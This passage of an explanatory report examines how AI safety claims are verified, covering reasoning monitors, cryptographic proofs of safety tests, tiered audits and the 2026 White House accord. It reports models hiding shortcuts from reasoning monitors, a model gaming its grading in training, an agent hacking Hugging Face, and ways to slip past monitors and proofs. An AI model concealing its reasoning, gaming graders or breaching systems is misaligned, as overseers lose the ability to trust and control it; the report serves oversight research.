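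If a model takes a shortcut in one of every five tasks, about 1 in 37 of its clean pages would hide a shortcut using the early figure, and about 1 in 12 using the later one.

The run was small, so we cannot tell from these figures how often Argon itself hides shortcuts. Dragan and Popa use the result to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. They also report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

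The accident still bears directly on both companies' release decisions. Google's framework lists monitoring a model's written reasoning as an example of a safeguard for risky internal uses, so a safety case that depends on such monitoring also needs evidence about how Google trained the model. A developer that had not noticed the penalty would sincerely answer on the assurance checklist that it had put no pressure on the reasoning, so someone would have to inspect the training setup to catch the mistake.

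OpenAI's newer monitoring system depends less on what a model writes. According to OpenAI's August post on pacing, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity, then pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The detectors could have blind spots too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

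### How companies respond to outside findings

The formal rules don't show whether reviewers change anything. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence of what happens after outsiders report a problem. It extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, published between March 2023 and August 2026.

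A minority of the findings were warnings a company could act on. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. They could assess 179 of these against the companies' responses because those findings met preset criteria for significant risk.

A response counted as adequate only if the company publicly documented a specific, proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. By this standard, 154 of the 179 findings (86%) had no adequate response. The researchers documented some use of the findings in government policy for 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

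The 86% of warnings counted as unanswered may include some that companies acted on. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not responding, and so would one that published the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had silently fixed the problems in half of these 154 warnings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. A company that had good reason to reject a finding and published a rebuttal would also count as not responding, because a rebuttal is not a mitigation. As with New York's missing bias audits, outsiders can confirm that a company acted but usually can't confirm that it did nothing.

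The study also covers more than release decisions. Many evaluators can test a model only after its public release. The most influential advice may be a private warning that leads a company to delay a launch, which a count of public responses would miss. The 86% figure is therefore weak evidence that review has no effect on authorization, though it is strong evidence that the public can seldom see the effect.

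OpenAI and Google both offer outside testing as a reason to trust their release decisions, but neither framework requires the person who authorizes a release to answer an outside evaluator's objection. OpenAI's advisory group may ask independent experts for their opinions, which it considers along with other evidence. Even when an evaluator finds a serious weakness and is mentioned in the published report, readers may be unable to tell whether the finding changed the decision.

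The Belfer researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Requiring a written response to each serious finding would be an easy first step. The company could disagree and release the model, but it would have to give a reason that the evaluator and the public could examine.

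## Cryptographic proof of how a test was run

When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had to take OpenAI's word about how the company had trained the model. Cryptography can replace the developer's word on some matters of authenticity in the test itself, such as which model the developer tested, which questions the model received and whether it produced the reported answers.

Suppose a developer claims that its model resisted 300 attacks, meaning prompts designed to get it to explain how to make a weapon. An outside auditor wrote them. The developer won't show anyone the model's weights, and the auditor won't show the developer the attacks in advance, because the developer could train the model to refuse those 300 prompts and little else. Four methods can help them:

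| Method | What a successful check shows | Who can check | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The model and the attacks are the ones fixed beforehand | Anyone who receives the files | The hash function and the date of publication |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact result | Anyone with the signer's public key | The signer's honesty and care of the key |
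| Hardware attestation | Known software ran this model on these attacks and got this result | Anyone with the chip manufacturer's public key | The manufacturer and the security of its chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model turns these prompts into these replies | Anyone with the commitment and the proof | The mathematics and the checking software |

### Commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. The developer hashes the model's weights, the auditor hashes the attacks and the code that scores the replies, and both publish the hashes before the test. If either later swaps a file, anyone who receives the new file can hash it and see that the result doesn't match the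 published hash. Hashing takes minutes even for a very large model.

The hash of a short, guessable file can reveal its contents, because an outsider can hash every likely candidate and compare. The usual remedy is to publish H(*r*, file), where H is the hash function and *r* is a long random number that the file's owner keeps secret until revealing both *r* and the file.

A commitment doesn't show that anyone ran the test, and it doesn't prevent selective reporting. A developer could publish the hashes of ten versions of its model and later report only the one that did best, and readers wouldn't notice unless they knew about the other nine.

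The laboratory that runs a test can sign the result with a private key in a fraction of a second. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring signed evidence for actions such as deploying software, but warns that a valid signature does not make the signed statement true. Someone who stole the laboratory's key could also use it to sign anything. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a receipt that a company signs for its own service as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

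The laboratory should sign the hashes of the model and the attacks together with the result and the date. If it signs only the words "0 successes in 300 attacks", the developer can attach them to a different model. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, each signature also covers an expiry time and a number issued for one request, so nobody can use old evidence for a new decision.

### A test inside a trusted execution environment

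A trusted execution environment, or enclave, lets the parties rely on a chip manufacturer instead of a laboratory. It is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The signed hash is called a hardware attestation.

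Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for safety tests. With the 300 attacks, it would work as follows:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs a statement covering both.
2. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer then sends the weights, and the auditor sends the attacks and the scoring code, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
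3. The enclave hashes what it received and runs the attacks in a sandbox, so that malicious code from either side can't alter the record. It releases only the overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the attacks and the scoring code to that result. The statement goes into a public log.

The prototype used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and ran it on ordinary processors because the chosen enclaves could not use GPUs. Generating 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, against $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the price, and the lack of a GPU accounted for the rest of the increase. If the model wrote 500 tokens in reply to each attack, the test would take about 23 hours and cost $8.70, compared with 12 minutes and $0.18 on a GPU. This is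 too slow and expensive for serving customers, but cheap for a test that a regulator needs once. Schnabl and colleagues think that enclaves with GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times the normal cost.

An enclave can attest that it made the compressed model from the full one, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then deploy the full model based on the compressed model's audit. But the audit is relevant to the full model only if the two behave similarly enough, which the attestation doesn't show and which may vary from one test to the next. On 500 prompts from a toxicity test, the compressed model produced toxic output 12 times and the uncompressed model 13 times, but on a test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51% and the uncompressed one 59%.

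Everyone who relies on the result has to trust the manufacturer, which for this prototype is Amazon, which also runs the cloud service. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, for example by watching side effects of a computation such as its timing. The parties could repeat the test on hardware from several manufacturers and decide later which attestation to believe, but then a single broken enclave could leak the weights or the attacks.

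One attested run also doesn't show that there were no others. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that only block communication, so a developer in control of the machine might be able to stop an embarrassing result from reaching the log. The auditor would know how many runs there had been, because the auditor has to send the attacks used in the test again for each one, but a reader of the log would have to ask the auditor.

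### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust a laboratory or a chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and later produces a proof for each reply that anyone can check without seeing the weights.

To make the file, software rewrites the model's computation as a very large set of equations and encodes the values at every step as polynomials. If the developer cheated at some step, at least one polynomial differs from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. At a random point from a set of size *N*, the chance that they agree is therefore at most

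*d* / *N*.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws most of these points from a set with about 2^124 elements, so a false step has almost no chance of passing. The points come from hashing what the developer has already written, so the developer can't choose convenient ones and nobody has to be present to supply them.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate such proofs for evaluations of arbitrary models. Their software proves the model's output for each test item and bundles the proofs with a hash of the weights. Anyone who later doubts that a company is still using the tested model can challenge the company to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash.

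The largest language model tested had 250,000 parameters, which was tiny even then. A proof for one token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and needed a 219-gigabyte key. Proofs for 300 replies of 500 tokens each would have taken about 13 years one after another, although computers could have worked on them in parallel.

South and colleagues also had to choose how much to reveal. A bundle of individual proofs shows every output, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. A further proof can hide the outputs and show only the final score, but nobody can then break the score down. They give the example of a face recognition system whose good overall accuracy hides much worse results for some groups. An auditor could find that pattern from the full set of outputs but not from a proved average alone.

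### FlashProve and its successors

Progress since then has been fast. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) still described existing systems as needing hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. On November 2, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which researchers at Anthropic and several universities and companies had tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick.

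*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU running FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. A single commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. FlashProve needs about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens from this model. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this took 14.3 hours the only other time it had been done.

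If each attack and its reply filled one 1,024-token request, a single GPU could prove all 300 in about 47 minutes. Proving them still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, but that is no longer an obstacle for a safety test.

A more serious limit is that the proof leaves out parts of how a reply is produced. Solberg writes that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither setting checks sampling, the random choice among likely next tokens that makes a model's answers to the same question vary. If the model gave dangerous help in one of every five tries, the developer could keep asking until it refused, and then submit the refusal. A reply that the developer has cut short also passes as a complete one, so the developer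 could submit a polite opening without the dangerous instructions that followed it.

Sable closes both of these gaps. It proves the whole reply, including where it stopped, and derives the random choices from a number that the company running the model did not pick. One GPU proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about six cents. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a recipient could work out the model's weights after about 20,000 of them. Solberg therefore recommends the system for auditors of open models, whose weights are already public.

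### Proving a slightly different model

FlashProve and Sable both prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model. Companies normally run models with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles at once. A rounding difference can change one token, which can change everything after it, so an exact proof needs a version of the model in which every rounding step is fixed.

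The whole-number version is not quite the same model as the original. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the two versions differed at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Solberg proposes serving customers the whole-number version and has written software that does so at a reasonable speed. If a company proves one version and serves the other, the proof is authentic evidence about a model that is similar to the product but not identical to it.

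Song takes the opposite approach. FlashProve-Next leaves the company's normal software alone and checks a random sample of its computation, allowing for rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, *k* random checks miss it with probability

(1 − σ)^*k*.

At the default setting, the threshold σ is one half and *k* is 105 for each of three kinds of check, so the chance of missing cheating at or above that threshold is 2^−105. A company that retried 2^64 times would have about a 2^−41 chance of escaping detection. But the company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without breaking the guarantee. Lowering the threshold to one tenth takes 6.6 times as many checks, and the overhead grows roughly in proportion.

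Song defends the default by arguing that a company trying to save money would secretly use a cheaper model, which would make nearly all the work in a reply bad, so the checks would catch it. This is a good argument about billing but a weak one for the 300 attacks, because a developer could replace the first token of a dangerous reply with "Sorry" and let the model continue, and the rest might well be a genuine refusal. With 105 random checks on a 500-token reply, the chance of catching that one token is about 19%. Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output, so a careful reader would know not to use it this way.

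Auditors also have to trust the checking software. Anthropic's team used Claude to help build FlashProve and wrote its main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match. A second checking program, written in Lean, has agreed with the fast one on every test proof, and a cautious auditor could use both.

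### No successes in 300 attacks

Now suppose that every commitment, signature and proof is in order, and that the model really did resist all 300 attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If people make 10,000 similar attempts a day, the result is compatible with about 100 successes a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 attacks are too few to show it.

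The proof changes neither figure, and it can use GPU time that would otherwise produce better evidence. FlashProve needs as much GPU time to prove 300 replies as it would take to run about 21,600 attacks without proofs. If the model resisted all of those attacks, the upper bound would fall to about 0.014%, or 1.4 successes a day. A regulator who trusts the tester should usually prefer the larger test. One who doesn't could ask the developer to commit to all 21,600 replies and prove a few hundred chosen at random, which is how South and colleagues suggest spreading the cost of challenges.

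The calculation also assumes that the auditor's attacks resemble real ones. If all 300 were variations on a single trick, they would give little information about other tricks, and real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. The bound also depends on correctly judging whether each attack succeeded. If an automated judge missed half of the dangerous replies, the bound would be about 2%, or 200 successes a day, even if the proof showed that the judge ran exactly as committed. South and colleagues acknowledge that, for now, such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

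### Linking the test to the deployed model

Showing that customers use the tested model requires a separate proof. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, when a company offers the model to the public, another enclave looks up the audit in the log, hashes the model and stops if the hashes don't match. Each reply then comes with an attestation linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. FlashProve can also link the tested model to the deployed one by checking replies to customers against the commitment used in the test.

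Constantin lists several uses Anthropic sees for these proofs. Outside evaluators could confirm that they are testing the model the public gets, and regulators could check that a company's chips are running only approved models. The first use would be valuable to a group like METR, but it would not answer METR's questions about training, because the proofs cover only what a finished model does with a prompt.

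Matching weights are not always enough either. A company can test a model with a strict system prompt (standing instructions hidden from users) and a filter that blocks dangerous replies, then deploy the same weights without either. FlashProve-Next includes hidden prompts in its commitment for this reason, but leaves out separate filters, which would need their own commitment. The auditor of the 300 attacks would have to list everything that protected the model during the test and have the company prove that each part is still in place.

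By the test in the first section, these designs mostly keep authenticity separate from the other questions, but they are described less carefully. Schnabl and colleagues say their system lets users verify that they are interacting with a "compliant" model, but users can verify only that the model got a certain score on a certain test. A model that gave toxic replies to half of the prompts would receive an equally valid attestation with a worse score. Before anyone can call a model compliant, a regulator has to set a passing score and give a reason to think that the test measures what the law requires.

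## Independent audits: AI Assurance Levels and the White House accord

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model gave particular answers, but someone still has to judge whether the questions were good and check whether the company has other models that nobody asked about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes giving this job to independent auditors at every "frontier" company, meaning one whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors.

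### What a frontier AI audit covers

In an audit of this kind, the auditors verify the company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Without the evaluation, a company could do well by claiming very little. Both tasks depend on information the company doesn't publish, such as internal test logs, incident reports and records of decisions.

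The audit covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behavior, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. According to Brundage and colleagues, SB 53 doesn't cover social effects and the EU code covers them only partly. The audit leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they let AI do their analysis.

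Auditors should assess the whole company, because an audit can describe a model correctly and still misjudge the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The auditors might study the public chatbot while staff use a riskier internal version with broader permissions. The company might relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might carry them out as part of a multi-step agent. Or the company might protect its public service well but its model weights poorly, so a thief could copy the weights and use them without the safeguards. In each case the finding is genuine but has limited relevance to the claim that the company is managing its risks.

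The auditors therefore also look at computing hardware and governance. If a company can't account for a large part of its computing power, it may have trained a model that the auditors don't know about. The auditors also learn who wrote an internal safety document and what incentives the writer had, which helps them decide how much to trust it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits from AAL-1 to AAL-4, where AAL stands for AI Assurance Level. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

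| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documentation and practice |
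| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to models' internals; samples of training and testing logs; safety cases; staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; detailed records of computing use; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
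| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet |

Suppose the company from the section on SB 53 ran three biology studies and wrote up only the most reassuring one. At AAL-1, the auditors would ask the model their own biology questions and read the company's account of the study. They would largely take the company's word that it had run no other studies. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They acknowledge that some professions would not call such a short engagement an audit.

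At AAL-2, the auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests, go through testing logs and interview staff in several departments. They would have a good chance of finding the other two studies. They would also check that customers are getting the model that was audited. But they would still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. If the company had run the worrying studies on a model it never disclosed, the auditors could easily miss those studies.

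At AAL-3, the audit covers everything the company does. The auditors watch major training runs and releases as they happen, and a large hidden model would leave a gap in the records of computing use. These checks work only if the monitoring is sound and at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think that a very skeptical party would still refuse to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

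AAL-4 draws on arms control and is designed on the assumption that the company will take every chance to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies examine the company. They destroy samples of its chips to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting computing power the company left out of its accounts. One proposed use is checking compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China.

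They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors in a company as a low-tech way to monitor it continuously, which is one feature of the higher assurance levels. METR already has a team embedded at Anthropic, but its study of acceleration there concentrated on one question, so it was far from an AAL-3 audit of the company.

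### What a level measures

An AI Assurance Level grades the audit, so a company audited at a high level could still be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Some invented numbers show how the level and the finding work together. The regulator from the first section thinks a model is safe with probability 0.70 and needs 0.90 to approve it. Suppose that 95% of safe models get a clean report at either of the first two levels. Unsafe models get one half the time at AAL-1 and a fifth of the time at AAL-2. Her probability that the model is safe then becomes:

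| | After a clean report | After a critical report |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| AAL-2 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Only the clean AAL-2 report justifies approval. Critical reports from the two levels are almost equally strong evidence against a model, because auditors at both levels seldom criticize a safe one. On these assumptions, a critical report from a quick audit is a good reason to hold a model back, even though a clean report from the same audit is a poor reason to release it.

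Suppose, though, that a fifth of the companies with unsafe models cheat and fool AAL-2 auditors completely. Unsafe models would then get a clean report 36% of the time (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2), and a clean report would raise the regulator's probability that the model is safe only to 0.86. She would need AAL-3, or some other evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty.

Moving up a level mainly improves authenticity and relevance. The auditors take less on the company's word, which makes selective reporting harder, and they examine more of the company, which makes abstraction errors less likely. Brundage and colleagues also connect the choice of level to how serious a mistake would be, so they treat warranted reliance as a separate question whose answer depends on the user. An audit at any level is a review and does not include authorization.

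The proposal therefore separates the five questions, but its terms could mislead people. "AAL-3" sounds like a safety rating, and the paper refers to certifications and to developers that "pass rigorous audits". FedRAMP renamed its authorizations because people misunderstood a similar label. A company could truthfully advertise that it had completed an AAL-2 audit without mentioning that the auditors' conclusions were very unfavorable. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want a public summary that gives the audit's level, scope and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

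Auditors and companies are expected to work together, and companies get a chance to fix problems before the results are published. This is good for safety, since it is better to repair a broken safeguard than to publicize it. But published reports will tend to be favorable, and readers may not learn how many problems the auditors initially found. It would help if the reports listed what the company had to fix.

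### Audits and release decisions

The main text of the proposal gives auditors no power to block a release. At AAL-2, they check whether the company followed its own release procedure, and one of the paper's sample conclusions is that "the release gate was followed for this deployment". That finding is useful, although the gate may have been easy to pass. At AAL-3, auditors review release decisions as the company makes them. At every level they recommend fixes, and the board and relevant executives receive the full report.

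If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavorable inference, as financial auditors do. Companies can correct factual errors in a draft and respond to its conclusions, and the final record should include their objections where appropriate. An arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes.

Findings should also expire. Each certification would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and a material change would trigger a downgrade or a new review. A company could not then use an audit of last spring's model to justify this month's release. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

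An audit finding binds a company only if someone else attaches consequences to it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defense, and specify the assurance level, the risks covered and the auditor's accreditation. A rule that specified only these things, and not what the audit must find, would have the same flaw as New York's Local Law 144, which lets an employer use a hiring tool however badly it did in the audit. A government buyer would also need to decide which findings disqualify a system.

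That is currently difficult because few laws contain substantive safety standards that auditors could apply. One idea the paper mentions is for governments to set a maximum level of risk for companies and let private bodies work out how to stay below it efficiently.

### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amazon and Microsoft, which have both signed the EU code, are not among the six.

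The accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies design the controls themselves and then submit them to internal and external review, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start" and said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports.

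The companies set no dates until December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of them has now agreed to do:

| By | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
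| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and to stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as an OpenAI agent did when it hacked Hugging Face in the summer. The promise about the board is the weakest of the five because the companies only "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

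As Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. If a company hires its auditor on December 31, the auditor has a month before the committee is due to meet. That is long enough for a quick AAL-1 audit but not for AAL-2, which takes months. The company also might not settle its internal standards until January 31, so the auditor might not know what standards to apply for most of that month.

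The committee could therefore meet on time and correctly conclude that the company has complied by hiring an auditor and writing its standards, before anyone has produced an audit report. The directors would learn very little from this about whether the models are safe. If the company then cited the hire as a reason to trust its models, it would be treating a promise of review as grounds for reliance. That would be a worse conflation than the one in New York, where the audit at least has to exist.

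The companies could have set a date for publishing each audit's scope and assurance level, even if they left the finishing date open. That would put much less pressure on auditors than a finishing deadline, and it would let outsiders see what kind of audit to expect. There is a case for leaving the finishing date open, because six companies looking for auditors in the same month will put pressure on a small field, and a deadline could reward whoever works fastest. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the market can supply encourages auditors to cut corners.

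The accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding". Both descriptions can be true, because a company that ignored its auditor would break no law but would embarrass itself with the White House, which buys AI and can cause problems for AI companies. But if the company publicly misdescribed the auditor's findings about catastrophic risk, it might violate California's ban on misleading statements.

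### Who counts as an auditor

Another gap, which Desai (2026) identifies in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the biggest risks fall outside it. Customers who saw only that the audit was favorable could mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system.

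Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of audits. Auditors would also need enough access and the freedom to report bad news. Under the accord, the company's internal team deals with the risks that auditors identify and a board committee oversees the response, so a softened report would weaken both the team's work and the committee's oversight.

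Schellman, the cybersecurity assessment firm that Desai heads, sells accredited AI assurance. Strict accreditation rules would probably help it against newer competitors, including nonprofits that know AI well but have never done formal assurance work. This is a reason to be careful with the proposed remedies. The criticism doesn't depend on Schellman's interests, because anyone can check whether the definitions are missing. The December commitments reported in The Jerusalem Post don't supply them.

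Brundage and colleagues propose more specific rules for independence. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit. People who move between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before working on audits. Audit firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and their fees would not depend on an audit's result.

Such rules are harder to apply in a field this small. Many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, so under the proposal they could do narrow technical work for a lead auditor if they disclosed the shares. Rules for financial auditors commonly treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each and exceed both limits, so it would need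 other clients or a looser rule.

The most serious conflict may be that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Even an auditor who is sure of this year's fee can worry about losing next year's contract. In finance, Enron and Wirecard showed how badly audits can fail when auditors depend on a few large clients. Insurers could pay instead, or regulators could pay from a common fund, or the industry could pay through a levy. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among these because there is little evidence about which works best. They urge progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026, which is also when the six companies are due to have hired auditors.

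Even an auditor who takes no money from a company depends on its goodwill to see its next model. The authors therefore also want standard contracts, so that a company can't choose the auditor with the easiest terms.

The proposals would create an "auditor of auditors" to oversee the firms, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials from bad auditors. It might test quality by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access. Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems, helped write the paper. These organizations might benefit from more demand for audits, but the proposals would also put them under supervision.

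### The June order and the draft federal Act

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models before release. Under the order, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can give US national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models for a 30-day review window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

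This has two advantages over the accord's audits. The reviewers work for the government, so they don't depend on the company for their next contract, and they see the model before the public does. But the company still decides whether to release the model. If an agency found on day 20 that it could break into power stations, the company could still release it on day 31, though it probably wouldn't. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found problems that developers then fixed before release. The review also concentrates on cyber capability, so a company could not reasonably treat it as evidence about biological weapons.

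The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, includes provisions on independent verification. If Congress passes it, its effect will depend largely on whether a bad finding has legal consequences or a company can comply just by obtaining the verification. A rule that requires only verification would be easier for companies to accept and easier to enforce, but it would repeat the flaw in Local Law 144.

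| Arrangement | Who examines | Whom a bad finding binds |
|---|---|---|
| The AAL proposal | Independent auditors | Nobody, unless a law or contract adds consequences |
| The White House accord | An auditor hired by each company | Nobody; a board committee oversees the response |
| The June 2026 order | National security agencies, if the company agrees | Nobody; the government can't block a launch |
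| The draft Great American AI Act | Independent verifiers | Nobody while it is a draft |

In each of the first three, the company authorizes its own release. The European Commission's emergency powers go considerably further.

### Auditing before the methods are mature

The main objection to starting now is that auditors don't yet know how to do the job. Brundage and colleagues themselves provide much of the evidence. No widely accepted criteria for frontier AI audits are detailed enough to apply. Many benchmarks have quality problems or fail to measure what they are meant to measure, and whether testers can break a model's safeguards depends on their skill. Companies change their systems so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

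A bad audit can also do harm. The public tends to believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. People might make the same mistake about AI and trust a model more after a shallow audit than they would with no audit. Fixed standards are also risky, because companies may optimize for the tests while the real dangers shift to areas the tests don't cover.

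Brundage and colleagues answer that waiting is dangerous too. American drug makers could sell medicines without approval until sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Auditors will also learn much of what they need by auditing. The accounting profession is already experimenting. Desai describes a new service that combines a traditional examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

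Early audits have already been useful, even with immature methods. METR caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer, for example.

That example suggests where auditors can begin. They need logs, interviews and long-established accounting skills to check whether a company ran the tests it described, reported all the results and followed its own release procedure. These are mostly questions of authenticity and procedure. Whether good results on those tests mean that a model is safe is a question of relevance, and the objection is much stronger there because the science is missing. An auditor hired this month could answer the first set of questions fairly firmly by the summer, but should be tentative about the second.

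Auditors risk limiting themselves to the questions they can answer. Cotra's warning about evaluators who check boxes in a safety case applies here, since a company could have perfect records of worthless tests. An auditor would avoid this problem by reporting that the records are complete but the tests prove little, provided the company publishes both findings.

The immaturity of AI auditing is also a strong reason not to reward companies for being audited. Some people have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. Companies would have less reason to prevent harm, and the people they harmed would lose the right to sue, even though the audits had established very little.

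## Proposals that record results, evidence and decisions separately

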